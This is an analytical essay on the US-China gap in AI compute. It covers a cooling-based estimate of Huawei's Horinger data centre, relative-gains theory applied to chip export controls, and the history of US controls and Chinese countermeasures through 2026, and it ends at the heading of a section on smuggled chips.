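The compute in a country's biggest data centre is easier to check than the national total. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof is a clue to how much compute is inside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the cooling equipment to estimate the compute at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

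Their satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out one zone because it had far too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four buildings that looked complete. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that these buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Cottier and Bye could see coloured ghosting on the cooling towers in satellite images, which is caused by moving fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area to allow for empty racks, and estimates that 170 megawatts were in use. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were using the power from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimate that there were about 105,000 Ascend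 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these make 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the confidence interval. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, so Horinger uses about 18% as much power. That works out to roughly 40% as much peak compute per megawatt, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Colossus 2 is the world's largest site by compute, but the largest by power is a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts.

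The largest site matters most for a developer who wants to do an enormous training run in one place, while the national total matters more for how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many users they can serve. A country with a large stock could spread it over many mid-sized sites, and China seems to have several of about the same size. Cottier and Bye think two others, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. But China's total can't be very large either. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, roughly as many as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count.

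### What a count of chips leaves out

The compute ratios above all rely on peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents for lack of a better measure, but warns that memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data), memory capacity and software are also critical. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market under the export controls, has only about 15% of the H100's peak speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. A chip generating text often spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so an H20 can do far more than 15% of an H100's work on that task.

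The error may go the other way for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, but cautioned that this comparison uses rated speed, which may not reflect real performance. As Huawei's share grows, the Chinese total will depend more on chips that outsiders have had little chance to test.

Better satellite images won't solve every problem with the Chinese data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. It rents nearly all of that space and, as a private company, doesn't publish the kind of accounts that analysts use for Google or Microsoft. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Estimates of China's AI chips are probably better, since Nvidia's accounts and Huawei's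 production put some limits on them.

Finally, having seven times the chips doesn't make a country's AI seven times as good, or give it a proportionate lead in time. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock takes about 20 months to grow sevenfold. If models improved only because developers had more chips, a sevenfold lead in compute might give a country a lead of about 20 months. Wang puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. The comparison is crude, because no developer uses a whole country's chips to train one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of their disadvantage in ways that a chip count doesn't measure.

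## Why a countable and durable lead makes states care more about relative gains

A government that knows roughly how many chips each side has must still decide how much the gap matters. Grieco's simple formula for this choice helps explain why denial is more attractive when a lead looks countable and durable.

### Grieco's formula

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco expressed a state's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, as

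U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the sensitivity coefficient, the weight the state puts on the gap between the two. A state with k at zero cares only about V. With k above zero, a state values the deal at more than V if it gains more than its partner, and at less than V if it gains less.

Suppose a deal gives a state 10 units and its rival 14. The gap is 4, so U = 10 − 4k, and the state refuses if k exceeds 2.5. If the rival gained only 11, the state would accept at any k below 10. These numbers, like the others used with the formula below, are illustrations, not estimates.

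Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than the rule Grieco stated in words. When a state would get 25 units and its partner 60, the state refuses under the rule. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state barely accepts. Lieshout's complaint about the status quo also applies to the formula, and one could answer it by measuring V and W against what would happen without the deal. This makes a large difference for chips, because if China could get most of the same compute elsewhere, an American sale would add little to W, and refusing the sale would take little away from China.

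### When denial pays

An export control makes both sides lose something. Suppose it costs its author a and the rival b. The author loses a directly, but the gap moves in its favour by b − a, which it values at k(b − a). The control pays if k(b − a) is greater than a, and rearranging this gives

b/a > (1 + k)/k

| k | Smallest b/a at which denial pays | Leak that cancels the benefit when b/a is 3 |
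|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | Denial fails even without a leak |
| 0.5 | 3 | Any leak at all |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |

The required ratio falls as k rises but never reaches 1, so even a state that cares almost only about the gap has no reason to impose a control that hurts it more than its rival.

The last column of the table shows how sensitive the result is to leaks. Suppose a ban costs the United States $10 billion and would cost China $30 billion if no chips got through. At k = 1 the ban is worthwhile, because the gap moves by $20 billion in the United States' favor and the United States gives up $10 billion. Now suppose China recovers 40% of its loss by smuggling chips or finding substitutes. China then loses only $18 billion, so b/a falls from 3 to 1.8. The gap moves by only $8 billion, which is less than the United States gives up, so it would have done better to sell the chips.

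This assumes that a leak doesn't change the author's own cost, which is true of some leaks but not others. If a smuggler buys Nvidia chips from a dealer in Malaysia, Nvidia has still sold them, so a falls along with b. If a Chinese company buys Huawei chips instead, Nvidia gets nothing. A ban can therefore survive a fair amount of smuggling more easily than the same amount of substitution. (How much actually leaks is a separate, empirical matter.)

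The condition also suggests why allies might disagree about a control even when they agree about its effects. The Dutch government gives up ASML's sales, and it may worry less than the US government does about how China's gains compare with its own. If k were 1 for the US government and 0.25 for the Dutch government, a control with a ratio of 3 would be worthwhile for the first but not for the second.

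### What durability is worth

So far the calculation has counted the gap only once, but a gap in compute can last for years. Let g be the gap in the first year and d the share of it that disappears each year. Let B be the yearly discount factor, which is the weight a government gives to something next year compared with the same thing now. The gap is worth g in the first year, B(1 − d)g in the second, B²(1 − d)²g in the third, and so on. The sum of this series is

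g/(1 − B(1 − d))

At B = 0.95, the total is 6.9g if 10% of the gap disappears each year and 1.6g if 60% does. The gap halves in six to seven years in the first case and in about nine months in the second. Durability matters less to a more impatient government, and at B = 0.7 the two totals are 2.7g and 1.4g.

Believing that the lead will last affects the decision in the same way as a higher k. Suppose a state that imposes a one-year ban takes a one-time loss of 10 and its rival loses 20, leaving a gap of 10. With k at 0.5, one year of that gap is worth only 5 to the state, less than its own loss. Counting later years at d = 0.6 raises the value to about 8, still too little to justify the ban. At d = 0.1 the value is about 34, which easily justifies it. Two officials who care equally about China's relative gains may therefore disagree about a ban because they expect the lead to shrink at different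 speeds.

Chokepoints give officials a reason to expect a low d, since a rival that can't buy EUV machines needs many years to develop its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, so a rival that sees a ban coming can't buy enough of them for the next decade. But the same paper acknowledges that denial encourages smuggling, methods that need less compute, and domestic supply chains, all of which raise d. A government will probably overestimate how long its lead will last if it judges by how slowly the rival was catching up before the controls.

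*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the durability of an AI lead more directly. It argues that countries which give up safety for an advantage over a rival are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits". In the formula, this corresponds to a high d. That doesn't settle the matter, because a lead that lasts only a year could still be very valuable if g is large, and the paper says the answer depends on what the temporary advantage delivers for national security.

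The formula also gives no finite value if the gap grows fast enough. At B = 0.95, a gap that widens by 6% a year is enough, because each year adds more to the total than the one before. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, and so to keep widening the lead, may be thinking of something like this. On that view, almost any loss the leader suffers from denial looks acceptable, but the conclusion depends on the growth continuing indefinitely.

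### Where the weight on the gap comes from

Grieco treated k as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain concern about relative gains by the constraints that states face. The states in Powell's model want only absolute gains, but they refuse to cooperate if the losses from fighting would be small enough, because a partner that gains more from a deal today might use the advantage to attack later. If those losses would be too large for either state to use force, neither has to worry about the gap in gains.

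For example, suppose two states expect to fight over territory that each values at 60 units. The deal from earlier would bring the first state 10 units and its rival 14, and the rival's extra 4 would raise its chance of winning the territory by 20 percentage points. Accepting would reduce the expected value of the territory to the first state by 0.2 × 60 = 12 units, which is more than the 10 it gains, so it would refuse, as a state with k = 3 would in Grieco's formula. If fighting became so destructive that neither state would start a war, the first state would accept, as if k were zero, even though its preferences had not changed.

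The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this approach with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, even though they behave differently. Following Powell's later work, the post concludes that how much a state cares about relative gains is an outcome to be explained, and that the original debate confused causes with effects.

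If Powell is right, the case for controlling chips depends on whether a lead in compute would help one side use or threaten force, which can't be determined by counting chips. The US government presents the controls as a matter of national security, aimed at the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries (Del Sozzo et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). But a war between two nuclear powers would do terrible damage to both, whichever had more chips, which is a reason to expect a low k. A high k makes more sense if AI could let a state use force with less harm to itself, perhaps by enabling cyberattacks that the other side could neither stop nor retaliate against.

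Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, raised a different objection, that a state can respond to a rival's larger gain by arming. In the deal that brings the first state 10 units and its rival 14, suppose the rival spends a tenth of its gain on weapons. The first state can match those 1.4 units and keep 8.6, so it is still better off with the deal. At that rate, the rival would have to gain 100 units before matching its spending used up the first state's whole gain. Morrow concluded that concern about relative gains shouldn't block trade even between rivals.

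Morrow's argument is quite convincing for ordinary goods such as cars or wheat, but less so for AI chips. It works best when a state turns only a small part of its gain into military power. A buyer of AI chips may be able to use the same data centre for commercial work one month and military work the next. It may also be hard to match the rival's purchase when chips are scarce. When memory makers are sold out, as they were at the end of 2025, a chip that goes to China may be one that an American company would otherwise have bought.

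There is also some evidence that k depends on more than the risk of war. *Which Synthesis?* (Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, 2010) cites experiments by the political scientist David Rousseau in which the importance people attached to relative gains varied greatly between individuals and changed with the identity of the opponent. In a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what theorists gain from different assumptions about preferences and constraints. If Grieco is right, American officials might worry about a Chinese lead in compute even if they could see no way for China to use it militarily.

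### Two rivals or many

The number of states also affects how much relative gains matter. If there are only two states, the deal that brings them 10 and 14 leaves the first state 4 behind its only rival. If there is also a third state that gains nothing, the first state's two rivals gain 7 on average, which puts it 3 ahead of that average. If it compares itself with the average, it accepts the deal however large its k is, because refusing would give up its advantage over the third state.

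This is roughly the intuition behind Snidal (1991). *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* also found that relative gains matter less if the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both are better off if both keep it than if both break it. An agreement to limit AI development might have this structure, since each side could secretly keep developing. An ordinary sale of chips for cash usually doesn't, because neither side has much opportunity to cheat.

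Grieco objected in the 1993 exchange that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. The simple example above has a weakness of this kind, since it treats the third state as just as important as the rival. Being ahead of Portugal won't make a state that fears China feel much safer. Snidal answered with an additional proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco.

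Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions. The first was that states compare the sizes of their gains. Mosher argued that they compare percentages. The second concerned how the number of states grows. New states usually appear because an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did, and Mosher showed that concern about relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation in many such conditions.

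A country's lead in compute can grow in absolute terms while shrinking in percentage terms. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.7 million. If the United States adds 2 million and sells China 0.5 million, the American lead grows from 12.3 million to 13.8 million. But the ratio falls from 8.2 to 7.3, so an official who looks at percentages will think that the United States has lost ground. Scaling laws support the percentage view, because they relate a model's improvement to how many times its developers multiply their compute. Each added chip increases the smaller stock by a larger percentage, so sales to the country that is behind look especially dangerous to the country in front.

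Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, because with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state would be unlikely to make itself safer by cutting trade, and economic conflict could make a potential enemy more hostile. American chip controls are hard to reconcile with this prediction, but they fit its reasoning fairly well, because the competition in advanced AI is not among several great powers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as the principal competitor of the United States in AI. Akimitsu put the concentration index for developers of leading models at about 5,500 by country, which is equivalent to about 1.8 countries of equal size.

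Chokepoints help keep the number of players that low. A third country that wants to build its own leading AI industry needs chips from the same few suppliers, and the United States can influence whether it gets them. The allied governments that control those suppliers might count as separate players, since each has its own trade with China to protect. But when they adopt matching controls, they act as one bloc, and the contest again has two main sides.

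### Whether counting calms fear or sharpens it

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that being able to count a lead makes states worry more about it. A state that can't see its rival's gains may greatly overestimate them. Suppose a state with k = 1 stands to gain 10 from a deal and guesses that its rival will gain 25. Its utility is −5, so it refuses. If a reliable count then shows that the rival will gain only 14, its utility is 6, and it accepts. The count could also show that the rival will gain more than the state had guessed. Whether better measurement raises or lowers concern therefore depends on what the state believed before.

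Measurement can also make a bargain possible. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, drawing on earlier work by Keck, argue that relative gains rule out cooperation only if four conditions all hold: the states care strongly about the gap, the gains are hard to divide, the state that gains more cannot compensate the other with a payment, and it cannot do so with a concession on another issue. Compute is unusually easy to divide. If the United States had seven times as much compute as China and wanted to keep that ratio, it could in principle sell China one chip for every seven it added at home.

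Their main historical example is the partition of Poland in 1772. Austria and Prussia were bitter rivals, and the Austrian chancellor, Kaunitz, insisted on "perfect equality" in what each would take. Austria, Prussia and Russia spent most of the negotiations arguing about the value of the territories, with each playing down its own share. Austria received the largest area and population, while Prussia's share was more important strategically. The three powers then agreed to occupy their shares on the same date, so none had to trust the others to deliver later. Rivals who cared intensely about relative gains used measurement to reach an agreement, at the expense of the Poles.

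Austria and Prussia failed to make a similar deal over German territories later in the 1770s. Austria wanted Bavaria, and Prussia wanted Ansbach and Bayreuth. Each preferred to wait until the ruler of the territory it wanted died without a direct heir. Nobody knew which ruler would die first, so one side would have to support the other's claim and trust it to return the favour. When Austrian troops occupied part of Bavaria in 1778, Austria offered to recognize Prussia's claims, but Frederick the Great had convinced himself that a secret agreement gave Austria much more. Both sides could measure the land in the open offer, but Frederick feared that Austria would also gain land outside it.

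Compute resembles both cases. The two sides can count the chips in an open sale and exchange them for money at the same time, but China's total also includes unreported chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and to detect its diversion through third countries, but provide neither ability themselves. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips puts the American lead in the earlier worked example at about 5 to 11 times, so officials can choose an estimate that supports either confidence or fear.

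Counting chips can also distort the comparison, because it captures only part of each side's gain. Suppose an American firm sells China 100,000 H100-equivalents for $3 billion. In a table of national compute, China gains 100,000 and the United States gains nothing. If an official puts those figures into Grieco's formula, V = 0 and U = −kW, so the official will reject the sale at any k above zero. The $3 billion, which might pay for research or more American chips, doesn't appear in the table. To judge the sale properly, the official would have to compare the value of the money with the value of what Chinese developers could do with the chips, and that second value is much harder to estimate than the number of chips.

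## How Washington and Beijing have acted on the belief since 2022

A government that thinks it can hold a lead in AI by controlling chips should be willing to give up sales to keep the gap wide. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described such a policy three weeks before the first major chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

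Suppose American firms sell their fifth generation of chips at home and the US government lets China buy the third. Under the sliding scale, China may buy the fourth generation when the sixth comes out. Both countries get better chips and the gap stays at two generations. Under the new policy, China stays at the third and the gap grows to three. Refusing to sell the fourth generation costs the American seller money and doesn't give any American a better chip. All the United States gets from the refusal is a wider gap, which is why this is a relative-gains aim. In Grieco's terms, k used to fall to zero once the lead reached two generations, and now it stays above zero however large the lead is. (Confusingly, Sullivan used the word "relative" for the old policy.)

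Much of the speech concerned absolute gains. Two of the four parts of Sullivan's strategy were investment and talent, including $52 billion for semiconductors under the CHIPS Act, and these would benefit the United States whatever China did. Sullivan also warned that the American advantage was not guaranteed to last. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay after he left office, he wrote that earlier policy had assumed the lead was durable, perhaps even self-sustaining. The officials who designed the controls thought the lead would last only if they worked to protect it.

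### The controls of 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to export chips to China if they exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so a chip that fell short on either count would be much less useful. The same rules restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, because restricting chip exports alone would have left China free to make its own. The thresholds were close to the performance of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and didn't rise as newer chips came out, so the gap between the chips China could buy and the best available would widen automatically, as Sullivan's speech implied.

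Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed for AI but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test for link speed and added one for processing speed relative to the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make resale to China harder. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and that "No way are we gonna let them catch up." She warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to fit just under the limit, she would put controls on the new one the next day.

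Nvidia then designed the slower H20 chip for China. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Chinese designers such as Huawei depended on foreign memory, so the control could hold back even processors that no American company helped make.

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered almost the whole world. It let the United States and 18 close allies buy chips freely, kept the ban on China and other adversaries, and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027 unless they met further conditions. The administration reasoned that Chinese companies could build or rent data centres in countries without limits, and that large AI clusters should be in places where the United States had influence. In May 2025, just before companies had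 to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Officials said it would burden American firms and insult dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. They also worried about losing ground to China, but their fear was that buyers who couldn't get American chips would turn to China instead.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, with the government taking 25%.

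The table shows the fastest Nvidia AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, with a licence where they needed one, and the fastest that Nvidia was selling in the United States. Speeds are relative to an H100.

| Period | For China | Speed | For the United States | Speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, until October | H800 | 1 | H100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | H20 | 0.15 | H100, H200 | 1 | About 7 |
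| 2025, except April to July | H20 | 0.15 | B200 | About 2.5 | About 17 |
| Early 2026 | H200 | 1 | B200, B300 | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |

This comparison ignores links, memory and the number of chips, but it still shows how sharply the December 2025 decision broke with Sullivan's policy. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, so letting China buy it looks a lot like a return to the sliding scale.

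The Bureau put the decision into a rule in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so a million H200s would increase that total by about half. Officials review each application separately, and Nvidia may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it sells to American customers. A seller must also show that the exports won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American buyers, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes. The government was therefore willing to let China gain compute but tried to limit that gain relative to the United States.

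In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures from the licence applications in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000. The approved chips would amount to 879,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H200s, but only about 130,000 if they were all H20s. They may not all have been delivered, and by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence.

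### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In early December 2026 Congress was close to turning much of the denial policy into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade away. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the three bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The leaders expected to publish the final text within days.

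The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also contains language against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, which had that purpose too, isn't one of the three bills in the package.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a clear reason to object.

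The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to check whether a chip has ended up in the wrong country, such as an inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip that reveals its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman said Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give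 smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

### Denying chips or selling them

American policy has moved between denying China chips to preserve the American lead and selling them to keep China dependent on American technology and to fund the companies that make it.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues for protecting the American lead in compute. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones on standard tests in 2025, but argued that the United States would still have far more chips, and better ones, to transform its economy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that a shortage of AI chips gives the United States both more leverage and more reason to care where each one goes. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, describes a more urgent version of the argument,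 held by Anthropic and others. They expect AI to speed up its own development, and think the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute and can slow down for safety only if China does too.

Supporters of chip sales to China, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, expect progress to be more gradual. They argue that controls push China to replace American chips, while sales keep its developers writing software for Nvidia's hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) makes the financial argument for sales, based on a model in which losing the Chinese market reduces American chipmakers' revenue and therefore their spending on research.

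This financial argument is reasonable for ordinary semiconductors but weaker for leading AI chips while they are scarce, because Nvidia can sell a chip to someone else if it can't sell it to China. The argument would become stronger if demand elsewhere fell. Scarcity also makes sales to China more harmful to other American firms. In 2025 Nvidia hoped to sell China the B30A, which had half the performance of the B300 at half the price, so a Chinese company could have matched one B300 by buying two B30As for the same money. IFP calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, and warned that selling it to China could leave fewer chips for American customers.

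Both strategies depend on the chokepoint giving the United States leverage. Denial works only if China can't find a substitute. Dependence is useful only if the United States can later threaten to stop sales and is willing to follow through, even though Nvidia would by then have more revenue to lose. Switching between the strategies may weaken both. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 reminded Chinese buyers that their supply could stop suddenly, which gave them a reason not to become dependent when sales resumed in July.

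### China's purchase limits and mineral controls

The Chinese government responded much as Hirschman's 1978 essay would suggest. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. The government also told the operators of new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a wider policy that is steadily replacing foreign suppliers in the Chinese market with local ones.

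Beijing accepted a wider compute gap in the short term so that the United States would have less control over China's compute in future, which makes sense if it cares a lot about later years. If it had only wanted to narrow the immediate gap, it would have bought every chip it could. It may also have been protecting Huawei from competition or holding out for better chips, and Washington did offer the H200 a few months later. Chinese companies may have wanted more American chips than their government did, since Nvidia and AMD probably wouldn't have applied to sell 3.4 million without expecting buyers.

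China has chokepoints of its own. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) says that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after the American controls on HBM. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it also required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some car factories soon had to pause production.

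The two governments then used their chokepoints to bargain with each other. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. In October, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule and provided for case-by-case reviews of uses in advanced chipmaking.

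Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October rule for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%. It also suspended, for a year, a new rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The truce didn't change the performance limits for AI chips, but it showed that China could get the United States to suspend an export control by threatening to withhold minerals.

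China is still more vulnerable to a loss of chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips into the products that depend on them using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It modeled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese economies. The ratio measures only exposure to losing chips, so it leaves out the harm that a shortage of Chinese magnets would do to American carmakers.

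China's ability to retaliate can change whether a cutoff is worthwhile for the United States. As a rough illustration, suppose the United States loses 10 units from a cutoff and China loses 27. By the condition in the previous section, the cutoff is worthwhile for the United States if k is above about 0.6. If China retaliates by withholding minerals, and the United States loses another 10 units and China another 2, the totals become 20 and 29, and k would have to be above about 2.2. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that the American chip industry can't realistically become self-sufficient, but that mineral reserves and approved alternative suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

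### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. An American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the earlier meetings, in May and September, had produced a framework for cutting tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

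The Shenzhen meeting added little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions an agreement to draft an action plan for "strategic stability". AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's account left out chip controls, rare earths and the truce itself. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic safety limits for AI, but the other accounts don't confirm this.

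Neither side seems to have wanted to give up its leverage. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The governments expected to meet in Miami in December to discuss another extension of the truce.

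### Other explanations for the same conduct

Much of what the US government did could have had other causes. One is a wish to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, which was an official reason for the October 2022 controls. In his speech, Sullivan also praised restrictions that had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. But the licences that the House committee disclosed included some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. A government whose main aim in 2026 was to keep chips from China's military would be unlikely to approve those sales. The approvals are little evidence of the Biden administration's aims, since it refused the chips to nearly all Chinese buyers, perhaps because it couldn't tell which of them would help the military. The military motive is also hard to separate from concern about relative gains,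 since on Powell's account the gap matters because of the danger of war.

Company lobbying explains the loosening of controls better than their tightening. Nvidia failed to stop the 2022 and 2023 controls. It had more success in 2025, when it lobbied with White House support to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored that measure, told Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia's influence seems to have weakened in November 2026, after reports that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, a suspicion Huang disputes. Huang resigned as chief executive that month but had returned by early December. Lawmakers quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) said the news made the chip bills more likely to pass. The scandal therefore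 partly explains the timing of the latest restrictions, although Congress was already considering all three bills.

Trade bargaining fits the events of 2025 best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip in talks with China, and the United States also traded away its restrictions on design software. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would have kept both. But a government concerned with relative gains can still make such deals if its rival offers enough in return, and the United States needed minerals from China. It also didn't trade away every restriction. It never allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China during two administrations and a year of trade talks.

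The US government spent little on protecting its lead in AI, which may be the strongest evidence that it was not firmly committed to keeping it. In 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls worldwide, had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets.

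## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse to license a chip sale to China, but with its small budget it can do much less about chips that are first sold to companies in Malaysia or Singapore. Some Chinese companies buy restricted chips that dealers smuggle in through third countries. Others rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was mostly legal until the United States changed its rules in November 2026.

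### How smuggled chips reach their users

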